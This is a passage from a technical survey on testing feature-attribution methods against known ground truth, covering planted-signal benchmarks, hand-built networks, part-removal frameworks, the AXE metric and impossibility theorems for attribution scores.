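*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, May 2026) presents a fast attribution method and a benchmark that compares it with four others. Each dataset in the benchmark has 5,000 examples, 20 inputs and three classes. To label each example, a rule computes a score for each class from five or six of the inputs, adds noise and picks the class with the highest score. The other inputs are pure noise.

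- In the *linear* task, each score is a weighted sum of five inputs.
- In the *sparse* task, the scores contain squares, a sine, a cosine and a product.
- In the *interaction* task, they consist mostly of products of two inputs.

Because the formulas are known, the benchmark has a true attribution for every example instead of one list for the whole dataset. In the two nonlinear tasks, the true attribution is the gradient of the true score multiplied by the inputs.

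AGOP-IxG also multiplies the trained network's gradient by the input, but first it filters the gradient with a matrix called the *average gradient outer product*, which shows the directions in which the network's output changes most across the training data. The filter keeps only the strongest directions, which suppresses sensitivities that appear in just a few examples.

The table shows the share of total importance that each method gave to the noise inputs, averaged over four runs, and the range of computing times per dataset.

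| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% | 0.02–0.1 s |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% | 33 s |
| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% | 2 s |
| Input × gradient | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% | 0.01 s |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% | 14–15 s |

AGOP-IxG also had the highest rank correlation with the true attribution in all three tasks: 0.707, 0.516 and 0.534. The maximum is below 1 for any method that gives every input a different score, because most inputs have a true attribution of exactly zero and share a rank. For such a method, the maximum is 0.76 in the linear task and between 0.52 and 0.62 in the sparse task, depending on the class. SHAP's correlation in the sparse task, 0.511, was almost the same as that of AGOP-IxG.

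The advantage disappeared on two real datasets. Katakam replaced each method's highest-ranked inputs with their averages, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. All five methods did about equally well, and AGOP-IxG ranked last on one dataset and third on the other.

The benchmark contains no suppressors, so it does not help settle the dispute about them. AGOP-IxG would not remove suppressors from the scores for a linear model with a single output. The gradient of such a model is the same for every example, so the filter leaves the relative scores unchanged.

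As in the RING and XOR tests, some of the importance given to noise inputs may be correct, because the networks may have used them to memorise training examples. Accuracy was 100% on training data with noisy labels, but only 84.0% to 92.1% on new examples. Katakam left out misclassified examples for a similar reason, but the networks may also have used noise inputs for correctly classified ones. If so, a method that filters out these scores matches the rule more closely but describes the network less accurately.

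## Truth taken from the network itself

A list of relevant inputs describes the data, so it can't show whether a network uses a noise input that gets a high score. To find out what the network itself uses, some researchers design the data so that a network can be accurate only by using particular inputs, some write the network's weights by hand, and some remove part of an input and record how the output changes.

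### Forcing a network to use a planted signal

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect cancer in X-rays, and some of the images come from a cancer centre that prints the time in one corner. Most of the centre's patients have cancer, so the network may learn to rely on the timestamp. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to explain why it is hard to test whether an attribution method would reveal this reliance. Even if testers added a timestamp to every cancer image, they would not know whether the network used it, because the network could still diagnose from the tissue alone.

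Their procedure first makes the original content of the images less useful:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r, and reverse it otherwise.
2. Change the image according to its new label, for instance by adding a watermark if the new label is positive.
3. Train the network on the changed images and the new labels.

If r is 0.7, even someone who recognised every tumour would match only 70% of the new labels. No rule based on the original content can be right more often than r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. The watermark matches every new label, so a network that gets 95% of new images right must be using it. If r is 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, and a nearly perfect network must rely almost exclusively on the watermark.

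The same argument from accuracy applied to the ANDOR rule earlier, and reassigning the labels makes it work for real images too. On a small test set, though, a network can exceed its average accuracy by chance. If r is 0.9 and there are 200 test images, a network that ignores the watermark and is right 90% of the time on average has a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 right.

A network can also use the absence of a signal. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. The network could use only the top of each image and classify the image as negative if there is no watermark there. An attribution map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative image would be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every area that any of the changes could affect, whichever change a particular image received.

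### How well attribution methods found it

Zhou and colleagues collected bird photographs and trained image networks to distinguish pairs of similar species. They planted one of five signals: blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a watermark. They trained 100 networks with r at 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on new images. Almost all the importance in these networks' attribution maps should fall inside the affected area.

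None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the importance inside areas that covered 40% of the image on average, compared with the 40% a random map would place there. The methods often located a watermark better than the absence of one, so explanations of negative predictions could be more misleading than explanations of positive ones. SHAP also found large watermarks more reliably than small ones, although people need the most help with artefacts they can hardly see.

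When r is above 0.5, the network can use both the planted signal and the original image, and Shapley values are one way to divide the credit between them. Suppose r is 0.7 and the network is perfect. Accuracy is 50% with no information, 100% with the planted area alone and at most 70% with the rest of the image alone. The planted area adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 30 if it comes second, so it averages at least 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the credit. This minimum share falls as r rises. In a series of 120 networks, SHAP's scores followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other signals, even though SHAP estimates Shapley values.

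The team also tested a text network with an attention mechanism, which gives every word a weight. They took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned the labels at random, and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs. In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were decoys. The informative articles received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys about 12.6%.

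The network's design probably explains this. Attention applies to representations that an earlier layer builds from each word and its context, not to the words themselves. Information about an article can therefore reach the output through the representation of a neighbouring word, so the network can rely heavily on a word that receives little attention.

*Rationale models* rule out this leak. One part of the model selects some of the words, and another part predicts from those words alone. In the simple version of the test, these models selected the informative articles almost perfectly, with one exception. When the test included decoys, the models sometimes selected them and left out informative articles, especially a version trained by reinforcement learning. The prediction also need not depend on all the selected words.

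### When only the planted signal predicts the target

Most simulations do not need to reassign labels, because only the planted signal predicts the target. Baer's (2026) program *xaitimesynth* generates time series with an informative stretch at a known position. Baer gives the usual defence of such tests, arguing that if nothing else separates the classes, a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted signal. Part of this argument is certain for the RING and XOR datasets, because their independent decoys cannot help a network predict new examples.

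The defence fails if the simulation accidentally creates a second signal. Suppose each series has 100 time points of random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one class, 30 of the points also contain a bump with an average height of 2, and in the other class they contain a wave that averages zero. If the experimenter then shifts every series so that its mean is zero, the first class moves down by about 0.6. The average of the other 70 points is now about −0.6 in the first class and 0 in the second, and it varies between series with a standard deviation of 0.07. A network could separate the classes almost perfectly without using the bump, and an attribution method that correctly showed this would get a low score.

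Even with no second signal, a network may need only part of the planted one. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) studies a popular test for networks that work on graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The experimenter attaches 80 small "houses" to a larger random graph. Each house is a square with a triangular roof, with five points and six lines in total. The network classifies each point as the top of a house, a shoulder, a bottom corner or not part of a house. The test treats the whole house as the correct explanation.

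When Himmelhuber and colleagues showed the trained network only part of a house, either the triangle or the square alone was nearly always enough for it to recognise a left shoulder. This makes low scores hard to interpret. A method called GNNExplainer had to select six lines for each point, and for shoulders its selections included only 51% of the house's lines. If the network used only the triangle, a method that selected exactly those three lines and three outside the house would score 50%.

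One proposal is to search for the smallest part of the input that leads to a confident, correct prediction and treat that part as the truth. This would make the test depend less on the experimenter's intuition, but a part that is enough for a prediction is not necessarily the part the network uses. Since the triangle and the square are each enough, the network may use either or both when it sees the whole house.

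### A network that counts colours

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) concluded that designing the data is not enough and that the experimenter should design the network too. They illustrated this with a network trained to separate two classes of image. Each image had a large object in the centre and a small one near the edge, and both objects differed between the classes. The trained network was 100% accurate with both objects or with only the edge object, but 50% accurate with only the central object, so it had learned to ignore the central object.

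The network was trained on just two images, one per class, and its 100% accuracy was measured on those same images. The example therefore shows that an accurate network can ignore a designed signal, but not that this happens often. Shah and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from experiments in which networks ignored 249 features that each predicted the label perfectly.

The hand-built network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. It consists of ordinary ReLU units, which output zero if their weighted sum is negative. Colours are stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the network first needs a way to recognise a number. For a whole number x, the expression

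G_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To recognise the number 5, the network computes ReLU(G₄(x) − G₅(x)). This gives 0 when x is 4, because neither condition holds, 1 when x is 5, and 0 when x is 6, because both conditions hold and cancel.

A colour detector adds the results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2. If the target colour is (255, 127, 0), a pixel of exactly that colour gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. A pixel that matches only two of the three numbers gives 0. Later layers add up the detections for each colour, and a final step turns the totals into class probabilities.

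Each test image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. Every pixel of the most common colour raises the probability of the predicted class, and every pixel of another patch colour lowers it by adding to another class's total. The truth is therefore +1 for pixels of the most common colour, −1 for pixels of the other three colours and 0 for the background. These values assume that removing a pixel means turning it grey. Background pixels are also used inputs in the broader sense, since painting one in a patch colour would change the output.

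Zhang and colleagues scored attribution maps by combining precision and recall into one number, and counted a method as failing if it scored below 0.5. A failure shows that the method cannot be relied on for every network of this general kind. A pass shows much less, since the method might still fail on other networks.

- *DeepSHAP*, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the coloured pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the signs did not count.
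- *LIME* first divides the image into regions, and its result depended on the program that did this. It failed with one such program and passed with two others.
- *Integrated gradients* and *occlusion*, which masks small squares, passed when the replacement colour was the true background grey, (20, 20, 20). They failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), which looks almost the same to a person.

Trained networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data, so Zhang and colleagues deliberately added units that switch on for any unfamiliar colour and feed into the totals through random connections. Masking with black fails because it activates these units, adding a disturbance unrelated to the pixel being replaced.

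The same disturbance affects a common way of judging attribution methods without a true list. *Deletion* removes pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the output falls, and *insertion* adds them in the same order. *Sensitivity-N* removes random groups of N pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed pixels' scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by each of these checks, again replacing pixels with black, and compared each ranking with the one based on the truth. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings are identical.

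| Check | Network that reacts to unfamiliar colours | Network that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three checks agreed less with the truth when the network reacted to unfamiliar colours. The individual figures are rough, because two unrelated rankings of eight methods have a correlation beyond ±0.74 about 5% of the time. In another hand-built network, which counts white pixels on a black background, black was the correct replacement and the correlations were between 0.94 and 1. But Zhang and colleagues had adapted the checks for that network to practically count the relevant pixels, so close agreement was likely.

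Setting a network's weights by hand gives the clearest truth about which inputs it uses, but the resulting network is unlike the trained networks that people want to explain. Each of its units does a separate calculation, while a trained network may spread one calculation over many units. An attribution method could do well on one kind of network and badly on the other.

### Removing a part and recording the change

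An experimenter can also measure what an ordinary trained network uses by changing its inputs. Masking can create unrealistic inputs, as with the hospital's two temperature columns, but in a simulation the experimenter can remove an object cleanly by having the program redraw the scene without it.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, built on FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds. Each bird has six parts (beak, eye, feet, tail, wings and body), and the combination of parts determines its class. The importance of a part is

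g = f(x) − f(x without the part)

where f is the network's output. The training images for FunnyBirds include birds with parts missing, so the network has seen such birds before.

The framework extends this idea to three other kinds of data. The first is black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second is time series, which the program makes by following the outline of a silhouette and recording its distance from the centre, so removing the tail changes one stretch of the series. The third is a table with three inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. For the table, the experimenter lowers an input by one step instead of removing it.

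Unlike the argument from accuracy, this approach also works for inaccurate models, because it measures what a model does. The time-series model, which was not a neural network, scored only 0.63 out of 1 for its predictions, but removing a tail still had a well-defined effect.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared each map with the truth by taking the smaller of the true and estimated importance for each component and adding up the results. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a method's estimates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the similarity is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. They tested nine methods, though not every method suits every kind of data.

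| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP (fixed windows) | – | 0.424 | – |
| T-SHAP (regions of interest) | – | 0.386 | – |

RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, LORE fits simple rules around one example, and T-SHAP computes Shapley values for stretches of a time series. No method did well on the silhouettes or the time series. The methods' ranking also depended on the measure. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest AUROC, 0.932, probably because it divides the image into regions first, which leads it to give little importance to the empty background.

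The gradient's near-perfect score in the table is weak evidence of its quality. The truth here is the change in output when an input is lowered by 0.01, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT instead compare the example with an input of zero, so they measure something different from the truth used here.

Under the rule that generated the table's labels, an input's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of changing it slightly. The rule adds 0.5 sin(πx₁/2), 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) and a smaller term for x₃, and the label depends on whether the total exceeds 0.6. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.1, lowering x₁ by one step reduces the total by 0.00006, and lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.004, which makes x₂ about 60 times as important by this measure. But raising x₁ from zero to its current value adds 0.5 to the total, while doing the same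 for x₂ adds only 0.04. A method that ranks x₁ first therefore orders the two inputs correctly by contribution but incorrectly by the effect of a small step.

### What single removals miss

Removing one part at a time can miss parts that can substitute for each other. Zhou and colleagues pointed this out for an "or" of two inputs, where removing either one leaves the output unchanged if both are present. The table shows how much the output falls for three simple networks that all output 1 when parts A and B are present.

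| What the network computes | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if A or B is present | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if A and B are both present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 for each part present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first network, removing one part at a time makes both parts seem unimportant, although the output depends only on them. An attribution method that correctly credits both would then get a low score.

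Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recorded only single removals, and redundancy is plausible in their data. FunnyBirds uses 50 of the many possible combinations of parts, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. A network could recognise it by either its beak or its wings. Some of the low scores for silhouettes and time series may therefore come from gaps in the truth rather than errors in the methods.

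This would be easy to check, because six parts have only 64 subsets and each requires running the trained network just once. The FunnyBirds training images also include birds with several parts missing, so the network should still work properly when parts are removed together. Shapley values computed from all 64 outputs would give A and B half the credit each in all three networks, so the full set of outputs is more informative than any single score per part.

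### Judging explanations without a true list

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argued against all fixed lists. They argued that a standard for explaining single predictions should be able to vary with both the example and the model, whereas a fixed list belongs to one or the other and can vary only with that one. They also objected to checks based on masking, because an explanation of a real case should not depend on how the model treats artificial ones.

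Their first objection applies to a list of relevant inputs, but less to the methods described above. Zhou and colleagues compare a map with a fixed area only after confirming, from the network's accuracy, that it uses that area. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compute the truth separately for each model and example.

The alternative that Rawal and colleagues proposed, AXE, tests whether the inputs that an explanation calls important can predict the model's output:

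1. Take the n most important inputs according to the explanation of one example.
2. Find the k other examples that are most similar in those inputs alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the example from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every example, and report how often the prediction is right.

Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first input is positive. If an explanation names the first input, the nearest neighbours on that input have the same output, so AXE is close to 1. If it names the second input, the neighbours come from both sides of the boundary, and AXE is about 0.5. The neighbours are all real examples, so computing AXE doesn't require running the model on artificial ones.

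Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models designed to mislead LIME and SHAP. These models make decisions about real people using only a protected attribute, sex or race. When they detect the artificial examples that LIME or SHAP creates, they use a harmless input instead, so LIME or SHAP reports that input as the important one. In all ten comparisons, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the protected attribute. A check that perturbs the important inputs failed in three of the ten, and one that perturbs the unimportant inputs failed in seven.

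This helps an auditor who suspects deception. But AXE measures whether an input predicts the output, not whether the network uses it. If a hospital's network uses only the Fahrenheit temperature, an explanation that names the Celsius temperature gets the same AXE score. Likewise, if a lender's model used sex and the data contained a close proxy for it, an explanation that named the proxy instead could pass. The ten comparisons did not test this case, because none of the harmless inputs was a close proxy, as their AXE scores of 0.68 to 0.77 show.

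AXE can also undervalue inputs that matter only in combination. For a network that computes the XOR of two coin flips, the score with n = 1 is about 0.5 even when the explanation names an input the network depends on. With n = 2, an explanation that names both flips scores 1.

### What one score can reveal about a network's behaviour

The methods so far ask whether an attribution score is right. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what someone can learn from the score about how the network would respond to a change. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

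- A method is *complete* if the scores for an example add up to the difference between its output and the average output for a set of reference examples, called the baseline.
- It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose the input is 0 in the example and 1 in the baseline. Completeness then requires the score to equal the model's output at 0 minus its output at 1, regardless of how the model behaves near the example.

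| Model | Behaviour near 0 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rises with the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Falls with the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Constant | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond differently to a small change, while A and D respond the same way but have different scores. A neural network can easily represent all four. For instance, B can rise at first and fall back to 0 before it reaches the baseline.

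Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this is possible for any behaviour near the example and any score, provided that the models can be flexible enough and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. Consider a user who looks at an input's score and decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour in any model that has it, and the specificity the same for the second. The theorem states that

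sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

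The poor result on the first question may be partly because a high score was taken to mean that raising the input would raise the output. For the model 2x with an average input of 0, the SHAP value at x = −1 is −2, although raising x does raise the output. Dividing the score by the difference between the input and its average, −1, gives the right answer, 2. The same problem with signs may explain why integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each input's lowest value, since no input can then be below its baseline.

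The theorem also concerns the score for one example, while many of the benchmarks described earlier average scores over hundreds of examples, which provides more information about a network. A score that does not show the effect of a small change can still correctly describe how the example differs from the baseline.

Someone who wants to know how the output responds to a change can simply try it. Suppose the question is whether a network's output stays constant or changes by at least ε when one input rises by up to δ. Suppose too that the output never changes faster than L times the input. The hardest change to detect is then a narrow spike of height ε, which must be at least 2ε/L wide. A random value in the range hits this spike with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so the chance that at least one of n random queries reveals it is

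1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries together have a 92% chance. There are no false alarms, because a constant output never changes.

Changing several inputs at once makes the search harder, but it can detect signals that can substitute for each other, which removing one input at a time misses. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a possible watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 queries would detect a change of 1% with a probability of over 90%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so at the same rate 20 inputs would take about 200 million, and testing a whole image would be impractical. These figures assume the worst-case network. Far fewer queries might be enough for an ordinary network, but only the larger numbers guarantee that probability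 of detection.
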